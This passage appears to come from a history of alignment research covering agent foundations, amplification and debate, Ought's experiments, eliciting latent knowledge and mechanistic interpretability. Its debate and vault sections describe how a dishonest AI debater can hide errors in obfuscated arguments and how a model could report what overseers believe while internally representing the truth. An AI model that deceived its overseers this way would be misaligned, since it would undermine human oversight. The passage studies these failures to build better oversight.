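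The success of deep learning also weakened the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to understand an agent's reasoning and goals before anyone built it, but developers now train systems whose workings they don't understand. If powerful AI was going to come from neural networks, a theory that didn't apply to them might arrive too late to matter. In 2016, Christiano made a similar case for what he called prosaic alignment, work that assumed developers would build advanced AI with roughly existing techniques.

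Language models later made one of the agenda's problems look easier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks that training on human text produces models that understand human values "fairly innately". That development can't explain a shift that was under way by 2018, and it addresses only part of the original worry. Soares and Fallenstein had already assumed that an advanced system could work out what people intended. They worried about whether it would act on that understanding, since people went on using contraceptives after learning that natural selection had "intended" sex for reproduction.

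Shorter expected timelines explain MIRI's decisions best. In 2014 its researchers described superintelligence as "still firmly in the domain of futurism". In 2018 many of them were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence was nine years. On that estimate, research that needs thirty years would probably finish too late.

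But more time alone would probably not bring Soares and Yudkowsky back to the agenda, because they also think the subject is too hard. According to the 2024 update, both believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability and should first find ways to make themselves smarter.

### The case for continuing

Defenders of agent foundations rely mainly on the old argument about testing. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, points out in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) that most kinds of engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen. He thinks AI developers will need that ability before they can safely build a superintelligence, which will go on learning, changing itself and dealing with other agents after any test is over. RESI, a new institute founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, similarly argues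 that tests are crucial for finding failures but can't show that whole classes of failure are absent. RESI's work is close to agent foundations but puts more emphasis on mechanisms that carry guarantees.

The argument shows that a good theory would be valuable, but not that anyone can find one in time. Gillen concedes most of MIRI's point about timing. He expects his team's work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and generally gives higher priority to slowing the race towards it. An employee giving a personal opinion under *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* defended the Agent Foundations team's past work, calling the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency.

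After leaving MIRI, Demski went more than a month without funding and asked readers for small monthly payments. Some work continued elsewhere, including the learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy's research is part of. In 2026 Demski, Garrabrant and Gillen joined Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni in the new team at Resolution. People from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded the organisation. The team's projects include a theory of concepts, a theory of trust and better foundations for game theory.

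Resolution has much more money than MIRI ever had for this work. It reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million was guaranteed and the rest depended on its hiring and need for computing power. The grant is weak evidence of a revival in agent foundations, because it covers all of Resolution's research and agent foundations is one part of that.

Resolution plans to use AI to do much of the research, which could help with the shortage of time. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, its founders argue that theory makes automation more reliable, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when people have to decide which machine-generated ideas to pursue. This plan is in some tension with the 2014 agenda, which concentrated on problems that people could not safely delegate to machines. A person or a simple program can check a proof without trusting the AI that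 wrote it, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes the system they are worried about. Gillen isn't sure how much the automation will help.

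## Amplification and debate, 2018 to 2022

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on human judgements, a method that works only where people can judge what the system produces. Anyone can tell whether a simulated robot did a backflip, but far fewer people could tell whether a plan for a city's transit system is good, and waiting for the outcome would take years. Amplification and debate both try to get past this limit by having AI systems help the people who supervise them. OpenAI researchers published the main papers on both methods in 2018, and Paul Christiano co-wrote each.

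### How amplification works

*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) explains iterated amplification with an imaginary person called Hannah. Hannah answers many questions, and developers train a model to imitate her answers. This first model is slightly worse than Hannah but far faster. Hannah then takes on a harder question by splitting it into subquestions, sending each one to a copy of the model, and using the replies to write her own answer. Hannah and the copies should do better together than Hannah could alone.

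Developers then train a second model to imitate these better answers without going through the subquestions. Hannah uses copies of the second model to help with still harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Hannah's work with the copies is called amplification, and training a fast model to imitate the result is called distillation. The method's full name is iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

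If everyone who receives a question asks three subquestions, answering the original question takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls with four levels of delegation and 88,573 with ten. Developers never have to run the whole tree, because each new model learns to approximate in one step what the tree beneath it would have produced. But Harth points out that an unlimited tree of Hannahs could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, and no fast model could learn to match it.

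For the final model to be aligned, every round has to preserve alignment. Hannah must be trying to answer honestly, and so must the group of Hannah and her copies, which means that many harmless small answers must not add up to a harmful large one. Distillation must also copy Hannah's behaviour without giving the model a different goal that produces the same answers during training. Harth treats the risk of a different goal as a separate problem that amplification does not solve. Small risks would also accumulate. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a bad goal, the chance of getting through 50 rounds without one would be about 60%.

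The method also has to produce capable models, or developers will use something else. Each amplification step must add more capability than the following distillation step loses. This depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small pieces, each done without seeing the whole. If problems at some level of difficulty can't be usefully split, or Hannah can't find a way to split them, the models may stop improving there.

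In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the training loop on five toy problems. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another, and the model has to say where an item ends up after many moves. The overseer can look up only one move at a time. To find out where an item is after ten moves, the overseer asks a copy of the model where it is after five, and then where five more moves would take it. At first the copies answer at random, so the model learns to answer only the easiest questions, but the overseer then uses those answers to work out slightly harder ones.

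Amplification learned all five problems almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers, but amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

No person took part, however. A hand-written program split the tasks, and Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The results did show that the loop can be stable without an outside score to guide it. For real tasks, the team argued by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They thought copies of a model would be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no careers or rivalries and can work one after another. Even a group that does only 10% better than one copy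 would give the next model something to learn.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at the proposal in *AI safety via debate* while trying to understand amplification better. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Developers train the model by having it play against itself, as DeepMind did with Go. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

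Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that a faster passport service takes two weeks. The judge sees only this single line of argument, not a full list of each place's merits. But because each debater has picked the point most damaging to the other, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they could have made.

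Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater trained to win will learn to be honest. Irving and his co-authors said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting, but they offered an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

A judge who can do only calculations of manageable length can, working alone, solve the problems in a class called P. If someone supplies a proposed solution, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find, as with a large sudoku. If two perfect debaters argue for a manageable number of rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than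 the age of the universe.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice says how many primes there are up to about a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Bob must always know which half contains the error.

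The team's only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw just four or six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The table gives the percentage of images the judge classified correctly.

| Pixels seen | Random pixels, no debate | Debate in which the liar can change story | Debate in which the liar commits to one digit |
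|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The team emphasised the results in the last column, but the judge there chose between only two digits, whereas without a debate it chose among ten. The middle column is a fairer comparison, because the judge again has ten options when the liar can change its story, and it shows a smaller gain. The difference between the two debate columns also supports the team's point that in short debates, forcing a liar to commit early leaves much less to refute.

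Neither debater could lie about a pixel, and the judge was not a person whom a persuasive debater could mislead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the central claim would hold for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters more skilled than themselves at persuasion and deception. Irving's team shared the second worry, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and a skilled debater could exploit this. The team suggested taking majority votes, training judges, and finding out which questions people judge badly.

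OpenAI announced its debate proposal in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and released a web interface where people could try it. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it to a judge. Each could reveal one pixel to the judge. In informal games, the researchers found it very difficult to lie successfully.

### Experiments with people

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in ordinary language or to split up difficult questions, so researchers tested both methods with people instead. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) observes that a debate narrows down to one easily verified claim, much as factored cognition divides a task into manageable parts.

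Ought, a non-profit, built web apps to study factored cognition. Ought (2018) described Mosaic, in which people answered questions by asking further questions, and Relay, which let participants find their own ways of dividing a problem. From September to November 2018, programmers worked in relay on mathematical problems, and each had ten minutes before handing over code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) reported in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

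One participant commented that some problems arrived with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that reading them could take the whole ten minutes. Players made the most progress when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. When another reader asked what the researchers had learned about factored cognition from the experiment, Goldhaber answered that it hadn't been particularly informative. The groups had found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software.

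During 2019 Ought moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. By October more than 60 participants were together putting in over 150 hours a week. In the main experiment, which Ought (2020) reported the following January, an expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw only one step, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to be right. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

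The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges evaluated arguments with subclaims, the process accepted 11 claims under Ought's best settings, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall, 69% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 51% if every claim had been called false. The 69% is probably too high, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. With two other settings, the figure fell to 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

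In theory, deeper arguments should let judges evaluate harder claims. Ought's experiment did not confirm this, because Ought could not tell whether arguments with subclaims did better than arguments with quotations alone. Some failures came from the rules, which let the second expert object only with short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the second expert had no short quotation that settled the matter. Ought planned larger arguments and more flexible rebuttals, but a reader who later looked for further results found none.

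OpenAI ran human debates over the same period. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from the second half of 2019 on tricky physics questions, such as whether a melting ice cube with a large air bubble inside changes the water level. One debater understood the physics and defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They chose such a demanding target because, if the theory is right, honesty should have a clear, systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline would not show that.

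Free-form debates did not work well, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from their weakest points. The team therefore had the debaters break their arguments into explicit claims, choose one disputed claim, and debate only that claim in the next round. The debater who won the last round won the whole debate.

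Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity by making vague statements early on and later claiming whichever meaning was most convenient. In response, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so a liar has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting the copy. Developers can easily copy a model, but the human trials could only imitate this, for example by having two people play each side. Cross-examination seemed to help, and in theory it extends debate to problems beyond PSPACE.

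### Obfuscated arguments

The team could not fix the next problem. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate (*Debate update*). The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails because one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the error 1% of the time, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. The judge could do much better if the honest debater pointed to the error, as Bob does in the prime-counting game, but here the honest debater doesn't know where it is.

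Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody is known to have factored. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number has prime factors, without finding any. A dishonest debater picks a suitable dividing point and claims that there are no prime factors below it and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody has. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof behind the test contains a mistake in some unknown place.

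The researchers did not think this case would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably explain why one argument deserves more trust. Their physics debates worried them more. There, a dishonest debater could support a wrong answer with many relevant subclaims, each of which would probably be true if that answer were right and otherwise had about an even chance of being true. Some of the subclaims would probably be false, but neither side would know which. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, and they saw no reliable way to distinguish them from long honest arguments.

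The problem also affects amplification, which relies on large implicit trees of reasoning. A model may reach a conclusion through a short chain of reasoning in its own concepts, while the version a person can check is far too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how designers hoped to use the short version as a guide through the long one. This fails when the model's concepts do not help it find the error.

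Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. For example, if a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, a judge who checks ten random steps of a failed argument will find a mistake at least 65% of the time. Such arguments still go beyond what people can check unaided, but they fall well short of what the PSPACE result had suggested, and the two researchers called their earlier hope "overly optimistic".

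Irving and others had raised the general problem years before. The experiments added evidence that people could construct such arguments on ordinary questions, and that the arguments were hard to distinguish from honest reasoning.

### Doubts in 2022

Sam Bowman's group at New York University tested a simpler form of debate and published what Bowman called "A Small Negative Result on Debate" in 2022. Judges had to answer difficult questions about a long text without reading all of it. People who knew the text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but seeing excerpts from the text did.

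That experiment left out rebuttal, the part of debate meant to expose lies, but it does suggest that two opposing arguments are not enough on their own. Bowman kept working on the subject, and *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents debate between AI systems, moderated by people, as his group's main agenda.

John Wentworth attacked factored cognition itself that year in a post he called a rant. He argued that people are bad at splitting up hard problems, citing Ought's relay experiment as evidence. His objection is strongest for problems where finding the right division is most of the work. A mathematician may spend years looking for the lemma that makes a theorem manageable, and a hierarchy of people who each work for ten minutes might never find it.

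Supporters reply that everyone already works in pieces. Someone who returns to a project after a week depends on their own notes, and the relay participant said the experiment felt much like that. But someone returning to their own project also remembers a good deal that they never wrote down. The disagreement is largely about how much of that unwritten understanding hard problems require, which neither of Ought's experiments measured.

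### Why Christiano moved on

When asked in 2021 whether anyone was still pursuing amplification, Christiano said he still considered it a plausible way to train very capable systems, though not yet a fully worked-out algorithm. By then he had begun working on imitative generalisation, which he described as closely continuous with amplification and based on very similar assumptions.

One of his reasons was that amplification handles some tasks badly. Suppose an English speaker has to supervise translation from a language that nobody in the tree of helpers knows. A model could learn the language from a huge collection of texts, but the English speaker can't find out what an unfamiliar word means by dividing the question into subquestions. Christiano had once hoped that the learning could take place inside the tree. He came to think that the intermediate results would be too large for the model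 to memorise and would take too much computation to work out again each time.

Imitative generalisation trains a model to write notes that a person can use, such as a dictionary and grammar of the unknown language. Let *z* be the notes, and let each training example pair an input *x* with its correct answer *y*. Developers look for the notes that maximise

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here P(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data, and P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person using the notes assigns to the correct answer. The sum runs over all the examples. The person then uses the best notes to translate new sentences, and a fast model learns to imitate the translations, so how the lessons of the data extend to new cases depends on what people judge plausible. Useful notes might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would still need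 something like amplification or debate to work with them.

Christiano soon began to look for cases that would defeat this method as well. That search led to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report information it represents internally. The Alignment Research Center, which he founded in 2021, described the problem that December with the example of a diamond in a guarded vault. An AI system operates the vault and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the system might predict that the camera will show the diamond while internally representing the theft.

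Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault, using cases in which people know the truth. The reporter might learn to translate what the system knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. These strategies give different answers when the thief fools the cameras, but they give the same answers in every case that people can check, so developers can't use the training data to distinguish them. Christiano and his colleagues proposed many ways to favour the first strategy, and found a possible counterexample to each.

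Christiano proposes a training method, looks for any plausible situation in which it would fail catastrophically, and revises the method when he finds one. He treats a story about failure as "basically plausible until proven implausible". This explains much of why he changed direction, since someone who applies that standard will replace methods often, even when none has failed in practice. By Christiano's account, Irving was less worried by the same problems, partly because he wanted a method good enough to work in practice and was less concerned with the worst case.

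Christiano's views also changed earlier than his publication dates suggest. He said that until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without many large changes, and that by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamental new ingredients. The main amplification paper came out in October 2018. Much of his writing around 2020 was an attempt to make public the conclusions he had reached earlier. He had spent the years in between mostly on applied work, and he denied that he was returning to theory because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready.

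### Ought's research assistant

Ought kept working on decomposition but built it into a product, Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool and came to help researchers find papers and extract information from them. In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought set out the safety argument for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They wanted developers to build systems from reasoning steps that people can understand and check, rather than reward systems for good final results, which can encourage them to produce results that only look good.

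Literature review suits decomposition because it already consists of steps such as finding studies, reading their methods and comparing their results. It is also much easier than the problems for which Christiano wanted amplification, and users can check a doubtful answer against the original paper. Elicit could therefore show that decomposition was useful, but not that it would keep working beyond human ability. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

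The move contributed to an impression that Ought's research had failed. One forum user asked, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, and wrote that Ought's attempts at factored cognition had failed and made many people pessimistic. The user doubted that this counted against amplification, since amplification doesn't require every subproblem to be quick. Nobody answered, so the post shows little more than that this view of Ought was circulating.

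### Refuted, or never properly tested?

The human experiments were far too small to refute factored cognition. At ten minutes a call, the tree of 121 calls would take about 20 hours of work. The tree with ten levels would take nearly 15,000 hours, or more than seven years for someone working full time. Ought had expected to need automation for this, but the language models it tried using to split questions in 2019 reached only about 30% accuracy on a standard set of complex questions. People were capable enough to take part but too expensive to use in large numbers, and the cheaper models were not capable enough.

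Ought's results were still mildly discouraging. Steps that were supposed to be simple confused the judges, and in amplification such errors could spread up the tree. A supporter could reasonably have expected clearer success on film reviews. However, Ought had chosen tests in which success would have helped make a case for safety, and failing such a test is weaker evidence against an idea.

The evidence from obfuscated arguments is more serious, because better models would not obviously remove the problem. A stronger honest debater may be better at finding errors, but its equally strong opponent will be better at hiding them. Barnes and Christiano stopped believing that debate could verify any conclusion supported by a human-understandable argument, however long, but they kept the narrower claim about small or robust arguments. Later theoretical work published by the UK AI Security Institute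 (AISI) treats obfuscated arguments as the problem that new debate protocols have to solve.

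## The rise of mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2024

Christiano's vault problem gives one reason to look inside a model, since someone who could read its computation might be able to tell which kind of reporter the training had produced. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make networks readable in this way. They could start with existing networks, whereas early debate researchers had to use people in place of models.

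### Circuits in an image model

The agenda took shape at OpenAI in work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Most interpretability researchers at the time wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the connections between them, much as early biologists had studied cells.

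A neuron in such a network adds up the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight learned in training. It outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. Olah's team claimed that networks are made of features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations. A direction can be a single neuron, the simplest case, or a weighted mixture of many. They also claimed that weights connect features into circuits that people can read as algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They described these claims as speculative.

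Their best evidence concerned curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. The team generated images that excited one of these neurons as much as possible, and the images were full of curves. Photographs that excited it strongly also contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle took over. The weights also supported this interpretation, since each detector added signals from simpler curve detectors placed along the curve and subtracted signals from those facing the opposite way. Finally, the team set the weights by hand, using only their explanation, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. This test is probably the most convincing, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

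The team also found larger circuits. In one that spans several layers, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the pathways into neurons that respond to both.

Other neurons were much harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no obvious property. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

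One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested where polysemantic neurons come from. A neuron in one layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still distinguish them. Olah and his co-authors called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network save neurons for more important tasks.

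People in the alignment community liked that others could check this work. A researcher who thinks they understand a circuit can predict the effect of changing a weight, then change it and check the result. A forum post sharing the article, also titled *Zoom In*, praised its "specific, concrete, testable claims" as a possible foundation for a field. But the evidence covered a small part of one image model, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence of similar circuits in other networks.

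### Attention and induction heads

Many of the same people moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Most are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers contain neurons like those in InceptionV1 and process the information at each token separately.

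In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied tiny transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and they showed that each head has two separable functions. One set of weights, the QK circuit, determines which earlier token the head attends to, and another, the OV circuit, determines how that token changes the prediction.

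Attention heads in a one-layer model can learn patterns such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because where a head attends is computed separately from what it outputs, a single head that makes both phrases more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers could see these mistakes in the weights, but they were less sure that they had fully understood even this model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for one OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers could look up any entry, but the table was too large for anyone to comprehend as a whole.

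The two-layer models developed what the team called induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a story mentions Mrs Dursley, and the model reads her name as two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". A head in the first layer marks each token with information about the token before it, so "ley" carries a mark for "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, a head in the second layer uses that mark to find the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

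To test this explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The usual statistics of language don't help predict random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Larger language models also contain many induction heads, and the researchers thought these were a main reason models of all sizes can pick up patterns from the text they are given. *Transformer Circuits*, a post introducing the work to alignment researchers, called induction heads its signature finding.

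"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" showed that people could reverse engineer at least part of a language model, and it gave later researchers a method for tracing attention heads. But the team had made much less progress with MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They thought the clearest way forward was to find individually interpretable neurons, which they had rarely managed to do.

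### Finding a circuit in GPT-2, and testing explanations

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary", the indirect object, a higher probability than "John". In their account, a circuit of attention heads produces this result. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name into the prediction. The work showed that the method could be applied to a model trained for general use, and later researchers used the task to test new tools.

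Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, pointed out in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that the explanation covers only the choice of a single token. It shows why the model gives Mary a higher probability than John, but not why those two names are the main candidates. He estimated that explaining the full circuit and the method would take a three-hour video.

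Complicated explanations also need a strict test, because a researcher can easily find one that fits some of the evidence. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, proposed a test called causal scrubbing. The researcher first states which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what information each part uses. If the researcher claims that an attention head uses only the identity of the previous token, then the head's output on one text should be interchangeable with its output on any other text with the same previous token. A program makes many random swaps that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

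For example, a model's loss, a measure of prediction error, might rise from 3.0 to 3.5 when the program completely scrambles the parts under study. If the loss is 3.07 after only the supposedly harmless swaps, the explanation has recovered 0.43 of the 0.5 increase, or 86%. According to Segerie, Redwood reached 86% for induction in a two-layer model after refining its hypothesis four times. Redwood did not expect such hypotheses to become fully specific or fully understandable to people, but it thought the method could still confirm which components mattered.

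A score of 86% is respectable for a scientific explanation but would be worrying in a safety audit. A dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million texts would barely affect the average loss, so an explanation could omit it and still score far above 86%.

By 2023 Redwood had partly moved away from interpretability. Segerie suspected that Redwood had come to share his view that practical goals are usually easier to reach without it. This is a critic's guess, not Redwood's account. The modest results on a tiny model make it plausible that Redwood was disappointed, but they don't establish that this was why it changed direction.

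### Why networks might store more features than they have dimensions

The circuit in GPT-2 was made of attention heads, and it isn't clear that heads are the right units. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that heads can be polysemantic too. If neurons and heads both mix unrelated features, researchers need some other way to divide up a network.

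Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network in which they could watch this mixing happen. They generated artificial inputs and decided in advance what the features were. Each feature had a chance of being zero, which they could vary, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them:

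*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of feature values and *h* is the compressed version. Each column of *W* is the direction that stores one feature. To recover a feature's value in *x′*, the network measures how far *h* points along that feature's direction, adds a constant from *b*, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, giving more weight to important features.

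In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions. When every feature was usually active, the network stored only the five most important, as a purely linear model always would. As the features were made sparser, meaning each was active less often, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. It first placed the least important features in opposite pairs, then used more complicated arrangements. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

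Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in ordinary training, that it follows from sparsity, and that a network can do simple calculations, such as taking an absolute value, on features stored this way. They thought it "very unclear" what carried over to real networks. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports later theoretical work which found that, for some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute a set of answers than to store them.

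### Three features in two dimensions

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with three features stored in a plane. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours as its example. Each colour has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. Reading a colour back means measuring how far the stored point lies along that colour's arrow. An arrow measured along itself gives 1, and measured along either of the others gives cos 120° = −½.

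If only red is active, the network reads 1 for red and −½ for each of the other two. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers red exactly. If red and green are both active, the reading for each is 1 − ½ = ½, so the network recovers both at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

| Active features | Readings before ReLU (red, green, blue) | Recovered values |
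|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Weak features are affected most. If red has strength 1 and green has strength 0.4, the readings are 0.8 for red and −0.1 for green, so green disappears.

Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each colour is independently active with probability *p*, always at strength 1. Two active colours produce a total squared error of ½, and three produce an error of 3. The average error is therefore

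3*p*²(1 − *p*) × ½ + 3*p*³ = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

The network could instead store red and green at right angles, recover both perfectly, and always guess the average value for blue, with an error of *p*(1 − *p*). The two errors are equal when *p* is one third. If the colours are active half the time, sharing has an error of 0.56 and the simpler arrangement has one of 0.25. If they are active 5% of the time, sharing has an error of about 0.004 and the simpler arrangement has one of 0.048, about twelve times as much.

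Trained networks can arrange features in many more ways than these two. A space with many dimensions can hold far more directions that are nearly at right angles than exactly at right angles, and each pair of features stored along such directions interferes only slightly. Some of this interference is positive, and ReLU alone doesn't remove it. The network can subtract a small constant from every reading, but this also lowers the readings of features that are present. If interference raises an inactive feature's reading by up to 0.2, subtracting 0.2 removes the interference but also reduces a true value of 1 to 0.8. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats interference as distortion, with a tradeoff between less distortion and more capacity.

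### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's researchers saw two main ways around superposition. They could train models without it, or they could work out which features an existing model's activations represented.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues spent a good deal of time trying to give each neuron a single meaning by training models to use very few neurons at a time, but they gave up on this approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) explains why with the example of a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four equally common situations, A to D, each have a different correct next word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network is certain in that case but has to guess among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it comes on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training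 therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. In the real models the team trained this way, many neurons still had several meanings.

The other way relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once, which makes it possible to recover thousands of features from a few hundred activations. Normally this would be impossible, because many combinations of features could produce the same activations. An exact solution can take an impractical amount of computation, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which finds an approximate one.

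An SAE has an encoder that works out how active each feature is, and a decoder that rebuilds the original activations from those features. For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *w*ᵢ is a list of learned weights, and *b* and *c*ᵢ are learned constants. The decoder gives each feature a direction *d*ᵢ of length 1 and adds them up:

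*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that increases with feature activity and is weighted by λ. The SAE learns its features without labels, and researchers work out what each one represents after training by looking at the texts that activate it.

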